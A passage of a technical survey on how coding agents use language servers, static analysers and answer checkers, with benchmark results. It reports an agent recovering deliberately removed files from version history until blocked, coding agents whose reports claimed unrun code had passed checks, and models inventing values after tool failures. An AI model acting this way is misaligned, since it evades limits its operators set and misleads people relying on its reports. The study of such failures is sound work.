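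Language servers did slightly better in *SWE-Master* (2026). With queries to pyright, MiniMax-M2.1 fixed 70.4 percent of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68.4 percent without, and GLM-4.7 fixed 67.6 percent, compared with 66.2. Both models also needed slightly fewer rounds. The gains of ten and seven issues are small enough that they could be variation between runs.

Lin and colleagues wrote the facts into the source files so that the agent doesn't have to call a tool to get them. Before the agent starts, their program adds a comment above each function listing its callers and what it calls, so the agent sees these facts whenever it opens the file or searches for a name in it. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues, the comments raised by 2.2 percentage points the share of issues where the agent's first five guesses covered every function that needed changing. They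 also shortened runs by 1.6 rounds and roughly halved the variation between runs, but used about 10 percent more input tokens.

In large projects, the comments could get in the way of text search. If hundreds of functions call the same helper, its name appears in hundreds of comments, and a search for it returns them all. Listing only each function's callers worked better in those projects. The comments also become wrong when the agent edits the code, unless the program runs again.

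### When a text search is enough

The results suggest choosing a tool based on the name being searched for. A search for `decodeBase64` in hono returns almost nothing but the function and its uses, and a language server can't improve on that. A search for `stream` returns mostly unrelated lines. The agent can tell these cases apart with one grep call by checking whether the name has more than one definition and whether the matches include many ordinary words. Xu proposes automating this choice but did not build or test such a system.

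The strength of the model also matters when the list is long. Opus found all 260 calls to `effect` in Vue core with grep, but Sonnet missed 11. A server's list is worth requesting here even if the name is fairly distinctive, because the model can copy it instead of judging hundreds of lines.

A rename needs both tools, because the lines where they disagree are the ones that need judgement. In the shop's code, those are the four lines that must stay the same and the form that must change. In a project with a distinctive function name, the tools might disagree on only one or two comments. To change the function's arguments, an agent with only grep also has to search for `order_sum`, the name `refund.py` uses to call the function.

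When a request names a class but not the files that depend on it, searching for the class name is the easiest thing to try. That search would probably have solved Paipuru's `BaseRepository` task. A dependency graph is more useful when the dependency passes through several files or when the agent tends to stop after reading one folder. Only the second case has any support in Paipuru's data.

Before relying on a server, an agent should check that the index is ready. It can request the references to a function that it knows has callers in other files. If the server returns only the definition, it has not finished loading the project, and until it does, an empty result for any other function doesn't show that the function has no references.

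## Repairing defects and checking warnings with program-analysis tools

A list of references tells a programmer where a program uses a function. Repairing a defect often takes a different kind of fact, about what the program can do when it runs. Suppose the imaginary shop gains a function that limits the size of an order:

```python
# shipping.py
def cap(quantity, limit_on):
    if limit_on and quantity > 100:
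        return 100
    return quantity
```

The warehouse can't handle more than 100 items in one order. A language server can list every call to `cap`, but the list doesn't show whether an order for 5,000 items can get through. That depends on where each `quantity` comes from (data flow) and whether any call can pass a false value for `limit_on` (possible paths through the program). Static analysers can compute both, though with gaps. Many security defects in C and C++ depend on the same two things, because a number that is too large can make a program write outside an array.

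### Asking for facts and being handed them

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APG*, gave a model access to facts of this kind about C and C++ programs. Their system runs a static analyser called SVF on the compiler's internal version of the program and stores the results as five graphs in a database. The graphs record, among other things, which functions call which, the order in which statements can run, and which variables may point to the same memory. An agent queries them through 38 operations, such as finding a chain of calls between two functions. One investigation goes like this:

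1. The model states what it needs to know and picks an operation.
2. It writes a database query, starting from a template for that operation.
3. The system checks that the query fits the stated goal, has valid syntax and refers to fields that exist. If a check fails, the model revises the query or changes its plan.
4. The database runs the query. The system summarises the result for the model and keeps the full record for people to inspect.
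5. The model asks for more facts or writes a patch, which the system compiles and tests.

The model could try up to five patches for each of 812 known defects. Zhong and colleagues compared APG with three other ways of giving the same model, GPT-4o, information about the program:

| What the model received | Fixed at first attempt, 277 defects from Multi-SWE-bench | Within five attempts | Fixed at first attempt, 535 defects from Defects4C and ManyBugs | Within five attempts |
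|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages of source code | 3.9% | 8.2% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Context from parsed code | 13.8% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Graph facts, assembled beforehand and put in the prompt | 15.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 18.4% |
| APG's operations | 32.8% | 45.4% | 29.2% | 41.6% |

When the model could request graph facts instead of receiving them in the prompt, first-attempt repairs rose by 17.6 and 18.0 percentage points, and average input fell from 45,800 tokens per defect to 4,200. Supplying the facts in the prompt beat context from a parser by only 1.4 and 2.3 points. A program that assembles facts in advance has to select them before it is known which ones a defect will require, and the 45,800 tokens probably contained a great deal that the model didn't need.

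The experiment doesn't separate the effect of letting the model request information from the effect of giving it less text, because no version gave it 4,200 well-chosen tokens up front. Supplying facts up front can work when they are few and relevant. In Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai's study, agents answered more questions correctly when given build graphs of at most 15,000 tokens.

Querying the database also works only if the model understands what it can ask for. When Zhong and colleagues removed the part of APG that explains what the items and links in the graphs mean, 68.4 percent of queries had invalid syntax or referred to things the database did not contain, and first-attempt repairs fell from 32.8 to 4.8 percent. The model reached 15.2 percent when it was simply given the facts, so it did much worse here, assuming that this test used the Multi-SWE-bench defects, as the matching figure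 of 32.8 suggests. With the explanations but without the checks on queries, 14.2 percent of queries were invalid and the model repaired 21.5 percent of the defects.

A valid query can still be the wrong one for the question. To find out whether one function can ever lead to another, the model has to follow whole chains of calls. A query for direct calls would run without error but return nothing if the functions were connected only through other functions. APG therefore takes an empty result to mean only that this query found no evidence.

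All these runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none of the alternatives was an agent that could search the files with grep and open them. The gain shows that how a model gets analysis facts matters a lot for a weaker model, but a strong 2026 agent might find many of the same facts by reading the code.

The evidence for a similar system, codebadger, consists of case studies. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) describes the system, which gives a model ready-made tools built on Joern, the analyser from Narasimhan's experiment. One tool returns a program slice, which is the code that can affect a chosen line, and another traces a value back to its origin. With these tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that libtiff, an image library, used an offset from its caller without first checking that it lay inside the image. The agent wrote a program that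 triggered the error, and a memory checker confirmed it. The maintainers had already fixed the fault in a later version, but the agent learned this only afterwards.

In a second case, the agent repaired a known overflow in the XML library libxml2 on the first attempt, with a patch close to the maintainers' own. It had the original bug report, including a program that triggered the fault. It began by looking up the affected function by name, which grep could also have done. Lekssays ran no agent without codebadger on either task and leaves a large quantitative test to future work. The cases show that a model can chain such tools on libraries of 127,000 and 335,000 lines, but not whether it needed them.

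### A model that judges warnings

Analysers also report possible defects, and many of the reports are false alarms. Suture, an analyser that looks for places where Android's kernel drivers use outside input without checking it properly, produced 251 warnings, of which 24 were real bugs. Someone has to sort the warnings, at the risk of keeping false alarms that waste a reader's time or discarding real bugs, which then stay hidden. Discarding a warning is harder to justify than keeping it, because it amounts to claiming that no run of the program can trigger the error, which only a sound analysis can establish.

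*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes BugLens, a system in which a language model judges each warning by working through the steps of a program analysis. The model first assesses what harm an attacker could cause by setting the flagged value to anything, ignoring all checks. This removes harmless cases, such as timer arithmetic that the kernel's programmers expect to overflow. For the remaining warnings, the model works out when the program reaches the dangerous line, traces the value backwards to find the checks on it, and determines what each check guarantees. It can request function definitions along the way, and the system takes the most common of several answers.

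The steps are meant for code like `cap`, which has a check that works only under some conditions. Li, Pei and colleagues found that a model given a simple question tended to label such code safe because it contained a check.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens kept all 24 real bugs among the Suture analyser's warnings and cut the false alarms from 227 to 9, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72. On warnings from a second analyser, precision rose from 0.04 to 0.33, but only one of those warnings was real. The perfect recall on Suture's warnings may be somewhat overstated. People had earlier dismissed four of the 24 bugs, and the researchers found those four by checking the warnings that BugLens kept, so a bug that both people and BugLens had dismissed would not have been counted.

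It also depended on the model. On 120 warnings from the sound drivers, 22 of them real, the results were:

| Model | Real bugs discarded, simple question | Real bugs discarded, BugLens | False alarms kept, simple question | False alarms kept, BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| o1 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
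| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 13 | 51 | 2 |

BugLens made five of the six models discard more false alarms, but it also made Claude 3.7 Sonnet discard more than half of the real bugs. Li, Pei and colleagues chose o3-mini as their main model because it did best at this task, so 0.72 is a best case.

### Adding the analyser's own findings to the prompt

An analyser computes many intermediate results before it issues a warning, and a model could use them to judge that warning. Panov, Shimchik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Increasing precision of static code analysis using large language models*, using warnings that SharpChecker, an industrial C# analyser, produced on 15 open-source projects. They used open models small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Each model answered in one call, without tools.

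One version of the prompt contained only source code, up to 300 lines above the warning and two below. Another contained the code along the path that led the analyser to its warning, with definitions of the names involved and short summaries of functions, such as whether a function can return null (no value). Recall here means the share of real warnings that the model kept. For a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the scores were:

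| Type of warning | Precision before filtering | Precision / recall, source code only | Precision / recall, with analyser information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource never released | 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Use of a null value | 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.89 |
| Unreachable code | 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.62 |
| Integer overflow | 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.81 |

For unreachable code, recall rose by 11 points with this model and by 27 points, from 0.42 to 0.69, with Phind, a version of CodeLlama. These are the largest gains in the study, but they don't mean that the models sorted the warnings better. With source code only, Phind discarded 58 percent of the real warnings and 59 percent of the false ones. With the analyser's information, it discarded fewer of both, 31 and 29 percent. In both cases it did about as well as random discarding would.

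The improvement is more convincing for resources that a program never releases, such as files left open. With the analyser's information, the Qwen model discarded 13 real warnings of this kind instead of 41, and 20 false ones instead of 17. The information made almost no difference for integer overflow. Panov and colleagues suggest that the summaries lacked the facts needed to judge those warnings.

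### A model that prepares the code and an analyser that decides

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a successor to BugLens that reverses the roles of the model and the analyser. A precise analyser can often rule out an error, but can't process a whole kernel. EVIDENT therefore has a model write a small C program, called a harness, that sets up the objects a driver expects and then calls the driver's real code. Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, then computes the values that each variable in this program could take. EVIDENT discards a warning only if Frama-C rules out the reported error.

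One of the bugs shows why relying on a model's own judgement is risky. An audio driver reads a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to an array of 16 items. The check is inadequate, though it looks sufficient, because the number is a 64-bit value that the driver copies into a 32-bit variable after the check. The value −4,294,967,279 passes because it is less than 16, but the copy turns it into 17, so the loop writes one item past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

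A harness can contain the same mistake. If the model sets the input to a sensible range, such as 0 to 16, Frama-C will correctly find no error in the harness, and the real bug will disappear. EVIDENT therefore makes every numeric input cover the full range of its type, and checks three things before it accepts a harness:

- The model's set-up code must not narrow an input before the driver receives it.
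- The analysis must reach the operation named in the warning.
- The analysis must not skip a step on the reported route to that operation.

If a check fails, the model gets the reason and tries again. A warning without an acceptable harness stays on the list.

Li and colleagues tested this on 200 kernel warnings, 40 of which were real bugs. That is more real bugs than in the first BugLens study, probably because this one counts every reported error that can occur, harmful or not. The comparison included OpenAI's Codex, which could search and read the whole kernel source, a text-search baseline that the APG study lacks. All the methods below used GPT-5.5.

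| Method | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) | Warnings left to read | Real bugs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 | 40 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 | 26 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 | 22 |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding real bugs | 123 | 11 | 66 | 29 |

EVIDENT has the lowest overall accuracy, at 71.0 percent against 73.0 to 76.5 for the others. But accuracy gives the same weight to dismissing a real bug as to keeping a false alarm. Real bugs make up 38 to 44 percent of the warnings each method keeps, so a reviewer using EVIDENT has more to read but spends no larger a share of the time on false alarms. The other methods produce shorter lists partly because they remove real bugs.

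With three other models, EVIDENT discarded between 78 and 98 false alarms and again no real bugs, while BugLens discarded between 4 and 17 real bugs with the same models. EVIDENT was least useful with GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model that often failed to write an acceptable harness and left 47 warnings undecided.

Two changes to the system show which parts prevent mistakes. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values itself and no checks followed, the system discarded 116 false alarms but also nine real bugs, eight of them because the chosen values were too narrow. When GPT-5.5 received the finished harnesses and Frama-C's results and made the final decision, it discarded 98 false alarms, four fewer than Frama-C alone, and four real bugs. For three of those bugs, it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers.

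EVIDENT kept all 40 real bugs, but this doesn't establish that it never loses one. If it lost 7 percent of real bugs on average, it would still keep all 40 about one time in 18. Nearly all the bugs come from two groups of drivers, and the researchers developed the harness checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model. The checks catch common errors in a harness but don't prove that it preserves every way of triggering the bug.

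Because of this caution, GPT-5.5 and Frama-C together couldn't dismiss 58 false alarms. In 22 of them, the code needed to rule out the error was present, but Frama-C wasn't precise enough to use it. In 21, a simplified stand-in for a kernel function left out a guarantee that the real function gives. Processing one warning takes about ten minutes, mostly to run the analyser, and costs about 50 cents for the model.

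### What search and language servers add on complete tasks

Most programming work isn't sorting warnings, and studies of whole tasks report much smaller effects. In *CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026), the search server that Jarmak's employer sells raised the average reward by only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent with the server had no local copy of the source code, and the agents with and without the server both ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

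Removing the local files makes this a comparison between two ways of reaching the same code. Jarmak removed them partly because, in early runs, agents that had both the files and the search server ignored the server. The benchmark doesn't cover programmers who add a search server to an ordinary checkout, and the benefit there could be larger or smaller. In some runs Claude recovered the removed files from the project's version history, until Jarmak blocked this.

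The gain was uneven across the 20 groups of tasks. Only three had a 95 percent interval that excluded zero, all in the server's favour:

| Task group | Tasks | Average gain in reward | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident debugging across repositories | 20 | +0.113 | 0.025 to 0.231 |
| Security work across repositories | 24 | +0.106 | 0.025 to 0.210 |
| Bug fixing | 26 | +0.099 | 0.017 to 0.197 |

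If there were no real effect, about one of the 20 groups' intervals would exclude zero by chance, so at least some of this is probably real. The groups about tracing vulnerabilities and incidents are also the ones where the relevant code is likely to be scattered.

Sourcegraph's sites carry two versions of the post, with different cost figures. Jarmak reports in one that the server raised the average cost of a task by about 13 percent, and in the other that it lowered the cost by about 30 percent, from $0.73 to $0.51. Both versions report that the agent spent 38 percent less time working.

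The benchmark provides little evidence about verified program facts, because the agents hardly used them. The server could resolve symbols and find references, but the agents used it for 7,993 keyword searches and 8,605 file reads, and no symbol-query tool was among the eight most used. Most of the gain therefore probably came from fast text search over many repositories.

In a later post, Sourcegraph compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the server with the stronger Claude Fable 5 using a local checkout. Across nine tasks, Sonnet averaged 0.698 and Fable averaged 0.568, but two of the tasks account for more than 80 percent of the gap. Sourcegraph also changed both the model and the tool, with no run of Sonnet without the server or of Fable with it. Jarmak, who wrote the post, calls the result an early signal.

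The language-server test in *SWE-Master* changed only the tools. Besides the small gains in issues fixed, the server shortened the two models' runs by 6 and 3 percent. The paper's larger efficiency figures come from a different experiment, in which the researchers gave their own 32-billion-parameter model the language-server tools and also trained it further on successful runs by stronger models that used those tools. Input tokens fell by 23.7 percent and the number of rounds by 17.5 percent, while the share of issues fixed stayed about the same, at 61.0 percent compared with 61.4.

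The researchers point out that that experiment can't show how much of the saving came from the tools. They would have needed to test a third version of the model, with the extra training but no language server. The tools alone shortened runs by only 3 to 6 percent in the other two models, so the training may account for most of the saving, though a smaller model might benefit more from the tools.

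## How models use, misreport and over-trust tool results

An agent can run the right query, get a correct result and still give a wrong answer, because the model may give the result too little weight or leave part of it out. If the result is false, the model may repeat it without checking the code. Most studies of coding tools record only whether the whole task succeeded, which does not separate these errors from others, such as an agent never calling the tool or a call graph missing some links. A few studies keep the task fixed and change only what the tool returns.

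### True and false notes about the same function

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) wrote a static analyser for C and C++ and had models look for security flaws in single functions, with the analyser's notes next to the code. For each risky operation, such as reading an item from an array, a note lists the conditions that hold whenever the program reaches it and anything the function fails to guarantee. The functions came in pairs from PrimeVul, a collection of real security fixes, with one version from before the fix and one from after. The study covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

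Giving two DeepSeek configurations true notes on everything the analyser had found raised their accuracy by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.03 to +0.07. Notes on just the operations that the fix touched raised it by 0.04 to 0.06, which could also be chance. Both configurations had plenty of room to improve, because the published rates imply that they judged fewer than 60 percent of functions correctly without notes, and guessing would get 50 percent.

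Liu and Gao also made up false notes. For the flawed version of a function, they wrote a false assurance that the missing check was there. One such assurance was that line 12 makes sure an array index isn't negative, when line 12 contains only `return -1;`. For the repaired version, they wrote a false alarm that a check was missing. A model could refute either kind by reading the function. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations.

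| Model configuration | Flawed functions detected, true notes | Flawed functions detected, false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

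In the same test on seven more models, false assurances significantly lowered detection in four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations and often raised it, because the model examined the operation, found the check and judged the function safe.

Two configurations in the table call most functions flawed whatever the notes contain, so they only seem immune to false assurances. On a later sample, qwen-plus detected 89 percent of flawed functions with true notes and 78 percent with false assurances, so its earlier result probably came from luck or bias rather than careful checking.

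The models' written answers suggest a reason for the difference. When given a false alarm, deepseek-chat disputed it in 80 percent of its answers, but it disputed a false assurance in only 28 percent. When Liu and Gao asked the same model directly whether each claim was true, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. So it could usually spot a false assurance, but during an audit it often didn't look. Liu and Gao suggest that a model searches for a check when told it is missing, but stops searching when told it exists.

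When a language server finds no references to a function, the empty result is also an assurance, since it implies that nothing depends on the function. If models treat that result as they treated these notes, they will often miss gaps in what the server found. The study didn't test reference lists, so this is only a guess.

### What notes can add when the code is in view

In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat predict the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, then split its reasoning into 1,257 claims. Of these, 337 were about the structure of the program, and all were correct. The others were about values in a particular run, such as the length of a list. The model got 3.0 percent of those wrong in one of the two sets of programs and 0.4 percent in the other.

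This limits how much program facts can help when the code is short and the model has all of it. A note that an `if` statement guards an array access repeats what the model can already read. The model goes wrong in the judgement that follows, for instance whether the guard is strong enough. In another preliminary test, on 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the notes came as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

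The perfect score on 337 claims measures precision, because it counts only claims that the model made. Links that the model missed don't affect the score, so it doesn't show that models always read short programs correctly. The models that Venkatesh and colleagues tested had to produce complete call graphs, and they missed many calls in programs just as short.

The result is also weak evidence about large projects, where a tool can give the model facts about files it hasn't opened, which it can't get from the code in front of it. Liu and Gao used functions of at most 150 lines, or 300 in one set, and the analyser ignored everything outside them.

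### Getting a model to check a note

Prompt instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. The best one presented each assurance as a claim to verify. In the first test, it raised deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions when given false assurances from 64 to 82 percent. On functions that Liu and Gao had not used to choose the instruction, detection rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could be chance. Printing the source line that a note cited had no effect, even when the line contradicted the note.

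A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model receives the function and the notes, and marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the code that settles it. A second call does the audit with the marked notes, including a list of the claims that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao fixed this method in advance and ran it once on 300 new pairs:

| Model | Flawed functions detected, false assurances as given | Flawed functions detected, claims checked first | Functions gained / lost |
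|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 23 / 6 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 15 / 7 |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is unlikely to be due to chance, and the step didn't lower its accuracy with true notes. The gain for qwen-plus was not significant, and neither was its 5-point drop in flawed functions detected with true notes. The step doubles the number of calls. In an earlier comparison, leaving out the refuted claims without mentioning them helped only half as much.

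A model that checks notes can also reject true ones. In the direct test, deepseek-chat refuted 2 percent of the true assurances but 45 percent of the true concerns. A system that let it remove every concern it refuted would lose many valid warnings. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models that judged Android kernel warnings made the same kind of error when they dismissed real bugs.

### Wrong results that look normal

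Models may scrutinize tool results even less than the fabricated notes, which sat in the prompt next to the code. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 arithmetic problems, giving them a tool that runs code and secretly changing the numbers it returned. When those numbers were off by 1 to 100 percent, sometimes with the sign flipped too, the models gave the false number as their answer in 35.5 percent of cases on average. On problems they could solve without the tool, the figure was 33.5 percent. It ranged from under 5 percent for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60 percent for GPT-5.4 nano.

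Trusting a code runner is usually sensible. When its results were correct, six of the models averaged 99.8 percent accuracy, higher than any of them scored alone. But they also adopted 40.2 percent of the false numbers that came through a tool call, compared with 1.8 percent of the same numbers when the user's message supplied them. The two setups differed in other ways too, such as whether the model had a tool at all.

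Some models noticed a conflict and still gave the wrong answer. When two Qwen models adopted a false number, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 and 96 percent of cases, and often included the correct value there. Across the code and web search tests, models warned the user in only 4.2 percent of the answers that contained false content. Telling six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their adoption of false numbers from 40.2 to 30.4 percent.

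Most of these models are small. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, but only with web search. These four adopted about half of the false answers. Larger models generally resisted better, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026), however, found that stronger models deferred more to a tool built on a neural network that classifies items in a graph. Neither study used a program analyser, so it is unclear how the strongest coding models treat one.

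Agents notice an explicit error much more often than a plausible wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8 percent is probably not real detection. The pyright server that returned only a function's definition before its index was ready gave a plausible wrong answer rather than an error.

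When a tool returns nothing usable, models sometimes make things up. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this on 1,024 items in which the tool call always failed. In 14.1 percent of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not returned or refused for an invented reason. Adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering cut this to 0.87 percent. The items concerned companies' internal systems, but the same instruction would be easy to add to a coding agent's prompt. The instruction can't help when the tool reports success but returns an incomplete result.

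*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared tool-using agents with the same agents given no information about the task. Reliable tool results clearly helped, but persistently misleading ones could leave the agents worse off than having no results. Evaluations of program analysis tools would also benefit from a tool-free comparison, because a drop in performance with bad data doesn't show whether the tool is still better than none.

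### Answers that differ from the tool's result

A model can also misreport a correct tool result in its answer. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) had four small open models write the final reply in conversations where the right tool had already returned its result. Two of their error categories closely match the failures in this report. Undergeneration, where the reply omits something the question required, corresponds to a missed element. Answer mismatch, where the reply contradicts the tool's result, corresponds to a spurious substitution.

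The researchers labelled 2,155 of 9,163 replies as faulty, or about 24 percent. Omissions made up 32.7 percent of the faulty replies (about 7.7 percent of all replies), and mismatches made up 14.2 percent (about 3.3 percent of all replies). The other faults were unsupported additions and claims about actions that no tool could perform.

Suppose a language server lists the import in the shop's `refund.py` as a reference to the `total` function in `billing.py`. The model could still omit it from the answer, perhaps because `refund.py` imports the function as `order_sum`, or miscopy the file name as `stats.py`. The programmer would then get the same faulty list that raw prompting can produce, even though the server's result was correct.

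The rates are a rough guide. Other models did the labelling, and their instructions described an omission as leaving out information from the tool's result, but didn't limit this to information the question required, so they may have counted some sensible summaries as faults. They also received only the first 2,500 characters of each result. The largest of the four models tested has 26 billion parameters, so a strong 2026 model would probably copy a short list more reliably.

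Coding agents also misreport their own work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build other agents, six final reports on newly created agents contradicted the run records. Four of the six stated that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol described the behaviour of a file that differed from every version it had run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe what the agent observed even if the task succeeded, so passing tests don't show that the report is accurate.

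### Checks on the finished answer

A program can also check the model's answer after it is written, which works even if the model doesn't ask for a fact or misuses one. Invented library functions are well suited to this kind of check. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) builds a table of every public class, method and constant in Android's official specification, looks up each one the model's code uses, and treats any name missing from the table as an error.

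*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work for Python. Between 8.1 and 40 percent of the models' answers used library features that don't exist, depending on the model and benchmark. Two type checkers, mypy and pyright, and a grammar built from the libraries' documentation caught between 14 and 85 percent of these invented features. After reading 600 cases, the researchers estimated that static checks could catch at most 48.5 to 77 percent, depending on the benchmark. Many of the rest depended on the input data or on an ambiguous request.

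The checkers also raised false alarms. When pyright checked GPT-4's answers to DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, half of the answers it flagged had no error.

Finding an error didn't mean the model could fix it. The share of GPT-4's DS-1000 answers that ran rose from 76.8 to 82.1 percent after OpenAI's o3-mini tried to fix the faulty ones using pyright's findings. It rose to 85.3 percent when o3-mini had no analyser's findings. The share of correct answers rose by less than two points in both cases. These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may use the findings better.

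While a model was writing, the grammar could also block any library call it didn't allow. In one example, the model replaced an invented option of a plotting function with valid ones but still drew the wrong plot. On one benchmark, all three small models in this test invented features slightly less often, but Qwen3 8B's share of correct answers fell from 33.2 to 28.3 percent.

#### Checking an explanation

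Explanations are harder to check than code, because a type checker has nothing to run on. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, translate the explanation into a form that a program can test:

1. An agent that can search and read files answers a question, such as why a program uses a variable that has no value yet.
2. A model turns the explanation into formal facts, for example that a variable has no value on line 375 and that its value reaches line 2538 of another file.
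3. Soufflé, a program that applies logical rules, works out whether the conclusion follows from those facts.

The researchers ran the agent five times on each of 20 bugs of this kind, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of the 88 after one translation attempt and 36 after five. It confirmed at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. Most failures came from the translation, which often left out facts from the explanation.

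In a second test, the agent had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and it was wrong on eight of 20 problems. The checker caught six of the eight errors, all false claims of equivalence, but also rejected three correct answers. It is strict by design and, by default, treats two functions with different names as different. Rejecting every claim of equivalence would have caught the same six errors but rejected six correct answers, so the checker's logic halved the number of correct answers rejected.

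The method tests whether the conclusion follows from the model's claims, but not whether the claims match the source code, which Sistla and colleagues leave for later work. A model that misreads a line and then translates its misreading could therefore pass. An ordinary program analyser could check many of these claims, such as whether a value flows from one line to another.

### Facts before the answer and checks after it

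Supplying a fact beforehand can prevent a mistake, but only if the model uses it. A check afterwards works whatever the model did with the fact, but it covers only the errors that the checker can recognise. The two would catch different mistakes in the shop program:

| Mistake in the model's edit | Does a list of references help beforehand? | Does a type checker report it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
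| calls a function that `billing.py` doesn't define | only by showing the right name | yes |
| imports `total` from `stats.py` instead of `billing.py` | yes, the list gives the file | no, both functions take one argument |
| adds a required argument to `total` but leaves the call in `checkout.py` unchanged | yes | yes |
| renames `total` but not the text that a form sends to `admin.py` | no | no |

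The second row shows the spurious substitution that matters most in large projects. The wrong name is a real one, so checking that it exists can't catch the error. The last row shows that facts and checks from the same kind of analysis share a blind spot, so using both gives less protection than it seems to.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Li and colleagues' work on kernel warnings, where the system began to miss real bugs when GPT-5.5 made the final decision instead of Frama-C. Leaving the decision to Frama-C also produces a test program and an analysis result that anyone can rerun, which are easier to audit than a model's written reasons.

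Analysers can settle few questions about a codebase outright, but they come close when listing call sites. An ordinary program can compare the model's list with the language server's and return any entry the model dropped or changed. This would catch the omissions and mismatches found in ToolHACE without a second model to judge them, but it would not catch calls the server missed.
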